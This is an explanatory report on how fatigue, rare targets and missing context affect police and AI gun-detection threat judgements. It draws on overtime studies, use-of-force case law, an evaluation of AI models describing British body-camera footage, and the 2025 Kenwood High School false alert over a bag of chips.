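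Ferrazares followed 11,156 officers through 5.3 million shifts between 2014 and 2019. Reports of force rose by 10 per cent between the first and third days of a run of working days and stayed high on the fourth. Stops, arrests and tickets rose briefly over the same days, then fell. Officers also spent more time parked and took longer to respond to calls. But arrests for offences such as disobeying an officer, which depend heavily on the officer's judgement, rose along with force. The amount of crime did not depend on which day of the run an officer was working.

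This is the strongest evidence that a run of working days changes how officers behave, but the cause could be frustration as much as lack of sleep. Ferrazares found large increases in force even in the first three hours of a shift, when officers should be physically fresh, and he takes this as evidence against physical fatigue. That argument addresses tiredness that builds up during the day, but not sleep lost on previous nights, which would affect officers from the start of the shift. Ferrazares accepts that he cannot fully rule out physical fatigue. Force reports also cannot show how many of the extra incidents were mistakes.

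Overtime studies have weaker comparisons but examine working hours directly. The NYC Department of Investigation's *Overtime Under Review* (2023) examined 993 New York officers over three years. After an average overtime spell of 4 hours 12 minutes, the odds of a force report the next day were 20.5 per cent higher, and the odds of a complaint that investigators later upheld were 36.8 per cent higher. The starting odds were low, at 1 in 683 for a force report and 1 in 11,075 for an upheld complaint on any given day. The department says its analysis cannot establish causes. A large protest, for instance, could lead to both long overtime and more use of force for several days.

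In *King County Sheriff's Office Overtime*, a study from Washington state, Anderson, Heineccius and colleagues (2017) found that each extra hour of overtime or off-duty work in a week was associated with 2.7 per cent higher odds of an officer using force the following week, and 3.6 per cent higher odds of firing a gun. They adjusted for the officer's age and for hours worked in that following week, since officers who work longer have more chances to use force. They could not adjust for the time of day or the district.

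Anderson and colleagues report that the risk of incidents rises exponentially with overtime, and they conclude that giving four officers four extra hours each is safer than giving one officer 16. But they used logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of an incident by the same factor for every added hour, so the exponential shape was partly an assumption. Sharing out overtime may still be good advice, but their regression does not test it.

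Night work is also associated with more public complaints. Riedy, Dawson and Vila (2018), in *U.S. police rosters*, followed 144 officers through 15,744 shifts and found that the odds of a complaint were about four times as high when officers worked back-to-back night shifts. When officers also had to appear in court between the two nights, the odds were 4.7 times as high. The researchers estimated sleep from the officers' schedules with a mathematical model rather than measuring it. Night officers may also meet more people who are drunk or angry, and so more likely to complain.

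### What changes for a machine

A gun detector does not tire, so running for 12 hours does not in itself raise its error rate. But its error rate may still differ between five in the afternoon and five in the morning, because the camera produces different images at those times.

Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of guns in daylight and 70 per cent after dark. Its overall rate will fall from 92.5 per cent in June, if a tenth of its working hours are dark, to 85 per cent in December, if four tenths are, even though the software is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but poor light may have had a similar effect in the 2022 school-district test of Omnilert's software.

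The people in front of the camera change as well. In winter they wear heavy coats that may hide guns and carry umbrellas that may look like guns. A school may also buy new cameras or move the old ones. The same problem arises for risk scores such as Durham's when policing changes.

A tired officer recovers at least partly with sleep, while a detector behind a dirty lens keeps performing worse until someone cleans it. A change in conditions, such as nightfall, can also affect many cameras at once. The owner can check for a decline in detection by having someone carry a dummy gun past the same cameras every month, at several times of day, and comparing the number of detections. Without such checks, a fall in alerts could mean either that there are fewer suspicious objects or that the detector has stopped recognising them.

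### Watching for something that almost never happens

Most gun-detection companies have people check the alerts, so fatigue can still affect the system's performance. These reviewers face two separate problems. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer a person watches. The rare-target effect is a tendency to miss things because they seldom appear, and it can affect someone who has just started watching.

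The tasks in the two kinds of experiment also differ, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. Vigilance experiments usually involve brief signals that the observer can miss by looking away. In screening work, such as reading mammograms, the image stays until the person moves on. An operator watching live video for a gun is doing something like the vigilance task, while an analyst checking a saved image is doing something like the screening task.

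The evidence for a vigilance decrement in real jobs is thin. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the effect, only four of which tested it in real work. In an early study of radar operators, detection had declined after 30 minutes among those looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. The brief published account did not give the number of operators. A later study put simulated targets into the live air traffic data of 16 radar operators and found no decline.

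The evidence for the rare-target effect is clearer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the task as an artificial version of baggage screening and reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

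Airport screening is the closest well-studied job to checking gun alerts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers require stronger evidence to report a target when targets become rare, so they report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects in each image. Some of this is sensible, because a person who knows that guns are rare should want stronger evidence before reporting one. But these changes become dangerous when missing a gun is much worse than raising a false alarm.

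Targets are often even rarer outside the laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that they appear in well below 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A gun detector filters out ordinary footage, so real guns make up a larger share of what the analyst sees. But if about 1 per cent of its alerts are real, guns are still as rare for the analyst as targets were when Wolfe's participants missed 30 per cent of them.

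If analysts dismissed 30 per cent of real guns, a detector that recognised 99 per cent would lead to warnings for only 69 per cent of the guns on camera. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an alert that marks the suspected object saves the analyst from searching for it, which should help with objects that people would otherwise never look at. But marking the object would not stop analysts from requiring stronger evidence of a gun after a hundred alerts in a row that turned out to be umbrellas.

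In *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, a laboratory study of simulated night work, people searching images at night responded more slowly and less accurately than by day, even though they spent less time on each item. On the harder of two tasks, sensitivity fell most on the first night. A monitoring room that runs around the clock has someone working during these hours every night.

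### One operator and several drones

Many police departments now send a drone to an emergency call to film the scene before officers arrive. These programmes began with one pilot per aircraft, and sometimes another person on a rooftop to watch it fly, but they are moving towards fewer people per drone. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports a talk by Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, who argued that the original staffing cannot continue. A city might find 15 operators for 15 drones, he said, but a network of 168 would need "a gymnasium full of people flying drones".

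Bry's answer is a drone that flies itself to the scene, avoids obstacles and follows a chosen person or vehicle while the operator studies the pictures, talks to the officers or manages another aircraft. He said more than 100 agencies now have the equipment and federal permission to fly several drones at once, though not all run large fleets. The figures come from Skydio, which sells the drones.

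If this works as he describes, a drone can go through a door before an officer does, and some officers will face fewer sudden confrontations. But the department has moved some of the tiring work from patrol to the control room, where an operator supervises the drones for long periods, including at night, because they are meant to be available around the clock.

A person who supervises several drones can be idle for most of a shift and occasionally have too much to do. Suppose there are four drones, and each needs attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others. None will need attention for about 66 per cent of the shift, and two or more will need it at once for about 5 per cent. Real emergencies would probably increase this overlap, since a shooting may require several drones at the same time.

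Better machines also fail less often, which improves safety but makes it harder for the supervisor to stay alert. Bry said that about one flight in 100 used to end with a drone unable to land in its dock, and that the rate is now about one in 1,000, with a goal of one in 10,000. If four drones each make ten flights a shift, their supervisor would see such a failure about once every 25 shifts now and once every 250 shifts at the target rate, or roughly once in a working year. A drone that starts following the wrong man may be harder to notice than a missed landing, and an operator who has seen it follow the right one for months has little reason to check.

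### Shorter shifts, rotation and planted alerts

Departments that want less tired officers often start by changing the length of shifts. *The Shift Length Experiment* (Amendola, Weisburd and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 275 officers in Detroit and Arlington, Texas, to work five 8-hour, four 10-hour or three 12-hour days a week for six months, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. Officers on 10-hour shifts slept more than those on 8-hour shifts, reported a better quality of work life and worked less overtime. None of these outcomes measures how well officers judge threats.

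The Chicago data suggest that the number of consecutive workdays deserves as much attention as the number of hours worked per day. Ferrazares estimates that more frequent, shorter breaks could reduce use of force and injuries without cutting officers' total hours. He projected this from the existing schedule, and his study did not test the change in any department.

Departments that limit officers' hours can still allow very long shifts. Anderson and colleagues compared King County's sheriff's department with others, including Pima County, which generally allows 16 hours of work in a day, and Los Angeles County, which allows 19 in a row. An officer who gets up two hours before a 16-hour shift has been awake for 18 hours when it ends, which is within the range that researchers compare with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. King County had no limit, and about 45 per cent of its officers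 worked at least one day of 16 hours or more in 2016. A limit would also have been hard to enforce there, because supervisors could not see the hours that officers worked for private employers.

Rotation between day and night shifts involves a trade-off. The visual-search experiment found the largest loss of sensitivity on the first night, and frequent switching gives people more first nights. But officers in Waggoner's study did worse after five nights than after three days off, so long runs of night shifts are also a problem. For people watching screens, rotation can instead mean changing tasks during a shift. Airport X-ray screeners in the study of real jobs normally worked for 20 minutes at a time, less than the half-hour after which the submarine watchers' detection had declined. Changing tasks this way requires enough staff to take over, and the multi-drone model was supposed to solve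 the problem of finding staff.

A supervisor can plant images of guns among the real alerts, so that analysts see guns more often and learn at once when they have missed one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried several remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Psychologists are still testing versions of this idea, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, because the effect is hard to eliminate.

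The extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit when nearly all alerts are false. Suppose that about one alert in 100 is real, and that planted guns raise the share of real guns analysts pass on from 70 to 85 per cent and the share of false alerts they pass on from 5 to 10 per cent. For every 2,000 alerts, the analysts would pass on about three more real guns and 100 more false alarms, or about 33 false alarms for each extra gun. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what follows a false warning, which could range from a phone call to the school office to officers arriving with their guns drawn.

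The main alternative is to have a second person check the same material. Two readers often examine the same images in breast screening, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A department could have two analysts look at each alert separately, but it would pay for twice as much checking, and both analysts might well miss the same gun if they were at the end of the same night shift.

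## Context: what a threat judgement needs beyond seeing an object

An analyst who confirms that an alert shows a real gun still doesn't know whether the person holding it is dangerous. To judge that, she needs context, meaning the facts beyond the object or gesture that can change what it means. There are roughly four kinds: the scene around the person, what happened earlier, local law and customs, and how the person responds when somebody approaches.

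### Four pictures with two meanings

On 22 November 2014, a police officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old boy who had been playing with a replica pistol in a park. The replica lacked the orange tip that marks such guns as toys, so if a gun detector had reported a pistol, its mistake would have been understandable. The best evidence that the boy was harmless was that he was a child alone in a park beside a recreation centre on a Saturday afternoon. A caller had also said that the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. The officers drove to within a few feet of the boy, and one of them fired within about two seconds of arriving. They then reported over the radio that he was about 20, so they seem to have misread the scene as well as the gun. Reading the scene correctly would have made a real threat seem less likely but would not have ruled it out,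 since children sometimes carry real guns.

Earlier events matter most when an armed man turns out to be a police officer. Suppose a camera records a man in jeans pointing a pistol at someone on the ground. He could be a robber, or a plain-clothes officer arresting a man who stabbed a shopkeeper a minute before. If he is an officer, his own team will know, but officers arriving from another district may not. Software that analysed the whole recording could in principle work out who he is if the camera also recorded the stabbing. If the stabbing happened round the corner, no analysis of the video would help, but a radio message from his team would identify him immediately.

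The law and customs of a place determine how much a weapon reveals about the person carrying it. A man with a rifle on his back may be acting legally in a small Texas town but would almost certainly be committing a crime in London. Suppose one harmless person in 10,000 carries a rifle openly in the Texas town and one in 10 million does in London, and that attackers are equally likely to carry one in both places. Seeing a rifle is then 1,000 times stronger evidence of an attack in London. A camera's owner can program in the local law fairly easily, but customs are harder to program because they depend on the setting. A rifle that nobody notices in hunting season may alarm everyone outside a mosque. Even knowing the law and customs isn't enough to establish what a particular man intends, because someone planning a massacre may carry his rifle lawfully until he fires it.

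The hardest case is the man in Baldwin's staged emergency who held a knife to his own throat. He was a danger to himself, but whether he was a danger to anyone else depended on what he did next, such as lowering the knife when the officer spoke to him or walking towards the officer with it. Nobody could have known what he would do from a picture of him first raising the knife, because he had not yet responded to anyone.

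### Why the law looks beyond the final moment

American constitutional law requires context because an object alone cannot show whether force was justified. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures, and shooting someone counts as a seizure. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must judge whether an officer's force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether the person is resisting or trying to escape. They ignore the officer's motives and must allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

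Courts must also ignore what the officer could not have known. FLETC's *Part II*, a page from the US government's police training centres, explains that if Officer Connor had learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, a court could not have counted it in Connor's favour. It also quotes the justices' warning that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". A programmer therefore cannot turn the legal test into a list of objects and gestures, although software could help establish some of the facts it depends on.

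For years, the federal appeals court that covers Texas applied a narrower rule in shooting cases, considering only the moment of the threat. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) shows how much that could leave out. In April 2016, on a highway outside Houston, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes for outstanding toll violations on his rental car. Barnes said he did not have his licence with him and searched through some papers, and Felix said he smelled marijuana. Less than two minutes into the stop, Felix told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine.

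As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. Two seconds later he fired twice into the car and killed Barnes. The lower courts examined only those two seconds. They ruled the shooting lawful because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and they did not ask why he was on the car. One appeals judge wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been allowed to consider the whole stop.

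In May 2025, all nine justices rejected the rule. They held that the inquiry into reasonableness has no time limit, because earlier events may affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. They did not decide whether Felix had acted lawfully, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

Context can also help the officer. The justices recalled a 2014 case in which a driver had fled from police for more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, before hitting a patrol car. Officers shot him when his car was almost stationary but its wheels were spinning and he had begun to reverse. A photograph of that moment would show a nearly motionless car, but the chase gave officers reason to believe that he would drive off again and endanger other people.

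The justices left open whether courts should fault an officer for helping to create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. California's law on deadly force does consider the officer's conduct before a shooting. Police trainers often oppose considering it. In Police1's *The science of split-second decisions*, Von Kliem of the training company Force Science argues that critics who say an officer should have kept his distance forget that "suspects get a vote". That argument is fair when a man is running at bystanders with a knife, but weak when the officer had time to stay back and chose not to. Force Science and its partner VirTra sell training and simulators to police, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

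European human rights law is stricter. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only where it is absolutely necessary for a purpose such as defending someone from violence. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether British soldiers had violated this article when they killed three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb they could set off by remote control. In fact, the three were unarmed and their car contained no bomb.

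The European judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But by ten votes to nine, they found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The American test concentrates on what a reasonable officer would have done with the information he had, while the European court also examines the conduct of the people who supplied the information and planned the operation.

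Kliem thinks it is unrealistic to ask officers to use the minimum necessary force, and compares it to telling a football player to tackle with the minimum necessary force. *McCann* is a partial answer to this objection. The soldiers had only moments to decide, but their superiors had longer to question the intelligence, and the court mainly faulted the superiors' work.

### Where skilled officers look

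Eye-tracking studies record where officers look in the seconds before they act, which gives some idea of how they gather information. The 2026 review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* describes a German comparison of 12 officers from a tactical unit with two groups of patrol officers, 25 in all. The tactical officers looked at the suspect's hands and hips for 17.7 seconds on average, compared with 12.5 and 9.9 seconds for the patrol groups. They looked at his face for 2.6 seconds, while the patrol officers spent about eight. The difference in attention to the hands and hips was greatest when the suspect had his hands in his pockets. The tactical officers were watching the place a weapon would come from before a gun detector could have detected one.

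Skilled officers also use what they have just seen. In a British study, 10 experienced firearms officers and 12 novices watched videos in which the suspect sometimes disappeared from view. The experienced officers kept their attention on the places where he was likely to reappear, while the novices' gaze became less steady.

Tactical training seems to matter more than years in the job. In a live exercise with 44 American officers, those who searched the scene efficiently made about half as many eye movements as the others, and each movement covered more of the scene. The two groups had served for about as long, but 72 per cent of the efficient officers had tactical training, against 53 per cent of the rest. The efficient officers were also more likely to return fire (85.5 against 50 per cent). However, police forces do not choose tactical officers at random, and they may give the training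 to people who already search a scene well. In the British study the experts were also nearly 20 years older than the novices, and all of them were men.

A more basic problem with using these results as evidence about context is that most of the tasks rewarded officers for finding a weapon quickly, and the experts did this partly by ignoring other things. The German tactical officers looked at the face least, and Finnish experts spent less time looking at the surroundings than novices did (1.5 seconds against about 2). That makes sense when the only question is what the person is holding, but an officer might notice from the face or surroundings that the person is in despair, or is 12 years old. Training officers to watch the hands could conceivably help explain why the better-trained officers in Baldwin's scenario seemed readier to shoot the man with the knife, though nobody appears to have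 tested this.

### Asking, waiting and stepping back

Unlike a fixed camera, an officer can act to get more information. She can ask a man his name, tell him to keep his hands where she can see them, or wait behind a car to find out what he does.

Suppose a camera records the same picture of many men, each standing in a street with a rifle, and 2 per cent of them intend to shoot someone. An officer behind cover calls to each man to put the rifle down. If 80 per cent of the harmless men and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones obey, their responses help the officer distinguish two groups that looked identical on camera.

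| Response to the officer | Harmless men, of 980 | Dangerous men, of 20 | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the rifle down | 784 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Does not | 196 | 16 | 7.5% |

In this invented example, the men who disobeyed the officer were fifteen times as likely to be dangerous as those who obeyed. But disobedience alone is a poor reason to shoot, because more than nine in ten of the men who kept hold of the rifle were harmless. Some may not have heard the officer or understood the language, and others may have frozen in fear. Asking a second question or watching for another minute would further help the officer tell which men were dangerous.

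But waiting can be dangerous. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Heusler and Sutter, 2022) cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it, aim and fire. Officers already aiming at the suspect took 380 milliseconds to respond to his first movement. An officer standing in the open who waits to see the gun move may therefore respond too late. Distance and cover matter because they let the officer wait without that risk. In Tamir Rice's case, the officers stopped so close to him that they had neither distance nor cover.

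Retreating is sometimes the wrong choice because, as Kliem points out in Police1, creating space can expose the public to greater danger if nobody has contained the suspect. How officers speak to a person also affects how he responds. A man in crisis who might respond to a quiet question may panic if three officers shout at him at once.

Laboratory studies provide little evidence of how well officers do this. Heusler and Sutter tested 60 German police cadets with live ammunition and life-size videos of a man whom the briefing described as probably armed. He drew either a pistol or a harmless object, such as a passport or wallet, with comparable movements. The cadets could talk to him, but he was a recording and reached for the object after 10 to 13 seconds whatever they said, so the test could not measure whether a cadet would have persuaded a real man to keep his hands still. A 90-minute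 course on where to look improved decisions to shoot the armed man more than ordinary firearms training did, but decisions about the harmless objects did not differ considerably between the two kinds of training.

Camera surveillance is becoming less passive. Control rooms can use loudspeakers to speak to people and drones to look from another angle. For now, a person in the control room usually decides what to ask and what the answer means.

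### When context misleads

More information does not always help, because officers can give too much weight to the wrong facts, as in the events behind *Graham v. Connor*. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car.

The friend explained that Graham was having a "sugar reaction", but Connor told them to wait while he found out what had happened in the shop. Graham got out, ran round the car twice and briefly passed out on the kerb. A backup officer said he had seen many people with diabetes and none of them had behaved like this, so Graham must be drunk. When Graham asked the officers to look in his wallet for proof of his diabetes, one told him to shut up and pushed his face against the car. He ended up with a broken foot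 and other injuries before Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The U.S. Supreme Court worked from this account, which takes the evidence in the light most favourable to Graham.

The officers had plenty of context, including the correct explanation, but relied on their experience of other diabetics. They could have checked the information about this particular man in seconds, and it should have counted for more than a general impression of people like him.

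Neighbourhoods and reputations can mislead officers in the same way. Suppose one man in 1,000 on the street carries a gun in one district and three in 1,000 in another. An officer who calls the second district three times as dangerous is correct, but 99.7 per cent of the men she meets there are unarmed. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court allowed officers to consider a high-crime location when deciding whether to stop someone, but held that being there is not enough by itself to justify a stop. A man's reputation for violence may also be accurate but a poor guide to what he will do tonight if his last violent offence was ten years ago.

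Expecting a weapon is especially risky because officers may fire before checking for one. In a Dutch study covered by the eye-tracking review, 36 officers took a shooting test, and in one condition a device could fire plastic pellets at their legs. This made them anxious, and the share of mistaken shootings rose from 11.8 to 18.3 per cent. They looked at much the same things as when calm, but they fired their mistaken shots about 80 milliseconds faster than their correct ones, which suggests that they decided to shoot before properly identifying the object.

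In a later study by the same team, three weeks of realistic practice did not reduce these errors. Officers can apparently learn to recognise a gun more quickly than they can learn to stop expecting one. In another experiment in the review, participants who did a 20-minute exercise in telling guns from harmless objects made an average of 0.48 errors, against 1.34 in a comparison group.

Beliefs about race can act as context too. In a virtual-reality study of 49 participants, those who believed more strongly that races differ in some essential way looked longer at Black suspects under stress, and looking longer was associated with more mistaken shootings. Software that takes in context can pick up similar associations. Language models, for example, graded ambiguous emergency calls differently depending on the race, sex or religion of the people involved.

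### Knives and events in British police video

Mustafa and Husain provide the best recent evidence of how well AI can recover context from police footage. They tested software that identifies a knife in a photograph and software that describes what happened in a body-camera video.

An officer uploads a photograph of a seized knife to the knife program, KnifeHunter, which ranks images from a catalogue of 543 types by how closely they resemble it. The program does not look for knives in street scenes. Mustafa and Husain scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when the right images are nearer the top of the list. If the catalogue contained two images of the right knife and the program ranked them first and fourth, the score for that search would be the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75 per cent. The overall score is the average over all searches.

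With about 125,000 irrelevant images added to the catalogue, the program scored 85.7 per cent on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 per cent on hard ones. Many of the hard photographs came from real investigations and showed the knife at an odd angle or partly covered. British forces already use the program, though nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. When it makes a mistake, an analyst can compare the suggested match with the knife itself.

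Describing an encounter is a different sort of task, because the software has to work out who did what to whom, and when. Mustafa and Husain used a list of 16 types of event, such as an assault on an officer or the use of a Taser. A reported event counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped sufficiently with the real one in time. The overlap had to be at least 30 per cent of the period the two covered together, so an event that really lasted from second 10 to second 20 could be reported as lasting from second 15 to second 25. The F1 score then combines two shares:

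F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of reported events that are correct, and *R* is the share of real events that the software reported. If the two are equal, an F1 of 63.1 per cent means the software missed about 37 per cent of the events, and about 37 per cent of its reports were wrong in type or timing or matched no event on the list.

| System | Event F1 | Reported events the footage did not support | Word error rate | Utterances given to the wrong speaker |
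|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 63.1% | 13.6% | 5.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 14.2% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7% | 29.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |

The last two columns show that the best system transcribed nearly all the words correctly but assigned more than a quarter of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, although it only had to choose between an officer, a member of the public and someone else. In a threat judgement, who spoke can matter more than the exact words. "I'll kill you" means something different when it comes from a man holding a knife than when it comes from the man backing away from him. Mustafa and Husain list speaker misattribution among the worst errors for a suspect, because a police record could attribute another person's threat to him.

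The scores for identifying knives (85.7) and describing events (63.1) measure different things, so the gap of about 23 points does not show how the tasks compare in difficulty. The test of events was also very small. Its 27 recordings last 118 minutes and contain 53 labelled events, so a single event changes the share found by almost two percentage points. News organisations published 24 of the recordings, so these show unusually dramatic incidents, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Only three recordings consist mainly of shouting or crowd noise, and on those the best system's F1 fell to 49.7 per cent.

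The labels are also imperfect. Two other AI models proposed the events and people then corrected them, so the list may omit events that the models missed. Another language model judged whether the footage supported each reported event. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events but accepted one of the 25 they had rejected. With so few rejected events, its true rate of such mistakes could be almost one in five. No officers described the same recordings for comparison. The models were instructed not to infer intent, so the study tests whether software can establish the facts behind a threat judgement, but not how well it would make one.

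### Better software or more information

Some of these errors should decline as models improve. The weakest of the four systems reported unsupported events at more than twice the rate of the best. All four worked from the same recordings, so the footage must have contained enough information to avoid many of the weaker systems' mistakes. The same is probably true of many mistakes about who was speaking, except where people shouted over one another or the microphone did not pick up a voice clearly.

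Others came from how much of the recording the software received. Each system got one frame per second, so a man could raise a gun and fire it in 360 milliseconds between frames. More frames would help even if the model stayed the same. Sound also helped. The F1 score of Mustafa and Husain's system was 56.5 per cent without its audio component and 63.1 per cent with it, though the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of sound, because a program that used the sound had already divided the recordings into sections for both versions.

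Avoiding a third group of errors requires information that exists but is not in the video. Software could combine the images with the emergency call, the local law on carrying guns, or a list of plain-clothes officers on duty. Each connection has risks. The call may be wrong, and a list of plain-clothes officers that every camera system could consult would endanger those officers if it leaked.

In two of the 27 recordings, the person whom officers were restraining at a stabbing scene turned out to be the victim. The people labelling the footage used the category "victim mistaken for a suspect" only once the recording made this clear, for instance because an officer said so. Until then, the correct label was restraint. Software that described the earlier footage perfectly would have reported only that police were holding a man on the ground, with no sign that he was the victim.

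Body cameras miss things that the officer could see. Force Science claims in Police1 that more than 75 per cent of the critical information in one of its studies appeared in eye-tracking recordings but not on the body cameras. That figure needs independent confirmation, but a chest-mounted camera doesn't turn when the officer turns her head. Recordings also often don't show whether the force was justified. Six of the 27 recordings show force that was later challenged in court or at a hearing, but Mustafa and Husain took this from the published reports and did not ask the models to detect it.

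Finally, some information does not exist until somebody acts. A program that has only a recording must treat everyone who produces the same recording alike. If a fraction *q* of those people are dangerous, it will be wrong about at least *q* or 1 − *q* of them, whichever is smaller. For the men with rifles, where *q* was 2 per cent, a program that classified them all as harmless would be right 98 per cent of the time but miss every attacker. Classifying them all as threats would catch every attacker but send armed police to 49 harmless men for each one. More training data cannot improve on this, because the recordings are identical. The program would have to wait for the man to do something else, or someone would have to speak to him.

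## What happens when a machine's warning reaches an officer

When software flags a possible gun on camera, somebody may have to go and check. Often this is a police officer, who arrives expecting a gun. Whether that expectation is justified depends on the software and on everyone who handled the alert before it reached the officer. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for example, police handcuffed four teenagers on 20 October 2025 because of an alert that safety staff had already cancelled.

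### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

At about 6.30 p.m., 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home from football practice. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, Allen had a bag of Doritos that his coach had given him. Shortly before 7.04 p.m., Omnilert's Gun Detect software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun.

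Omnilert's human monitoring team then checked the image and verified it because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, company spokesman Blake Mitchell said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Within seconds, the team forwarded it to the school system's safety staff. The Baltimore Banner later reported that 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

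The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except 7.21, which comes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7.05–7.06 | Three safety officials, one of them from the police, review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 | The principal contacts the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
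| 7.21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives |

Under the county's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter. Only the central safety office may validate or cancel an alert, and it calls the police if it validates one. Principals receive the same notifications for information only.

Kenwood's principal, Catherine Smith, opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators she did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general thought someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

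At least six police cars came. The students say officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the school system and the students place it before.

Omnilert's reviewer endorsed the software's mistake, and the three officials corrected it. The principal then raised the alarm again, and the school's police officer passed it on. Myriam Rogers, then the county's schools superintendent, defended the program in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*, saying it had done what it was supposed to do by alerting people who could take a look. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the process also sent alerts to people who could telephone the police despite having no authority to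 act on the alerts.

There was time to prevent the mistake. The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, and the principal had 11 of those minutes before she contacted anyone. A call to the safety office would have been enough. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes very badly wrong there are "multiple failure points", and there were here.

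### What the inspector general found and what the students allege

In findings published in November 2025, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the perceived threat came from the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, not from the bag itself. He was holding something near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Mitchell blamed the lighting and the bag's colours as well as the way Allen held it.

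If the hand was the main cause of the alert, a phone or a glove might have triggered it too. Posture data helped a laboratory detector stop mistaking a book for a gun, but at Kenwood posture seems to have contributed to the error.

The inspector general also found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. The software's design is weaker evidence than a test, because dark objects, for example, might be harder to distinguish against darker skin. A test would compare how often the software flags Black and White people holding the same objects in the same light.

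Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts the finding. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the boys had been White. Nobody could answer that by examining the software, because the principal made the decision.

The third finding was that fewer than 1 per cent of the county's alerts had required anyone to notify the police. The students' lawsuit presents this as a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, and The New Republic makes much the same claim. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because an alert can correctly identify a gun without anyone needing to call the police, as when a camera flags an officer's own pistol. The false-positive rate is probably high, but the finding does not establish that it exceeds 99 per cent.

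In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, put the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. That would average one false alarm about every 26 months for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, but one every two weeks for each of the county's 165 schools.

If Omnilert's reviewers checked all the county's alerts first, they passed on about a hundred that did not need police for every one that did. The company says it sends people anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Its reviewers therefore seem to use a low threshold and leave the harder judgement to school staff, which makes the local review essential.

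The four students sued on 17 November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, they accuse police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of inadequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and an order preventing the county from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on their claims.

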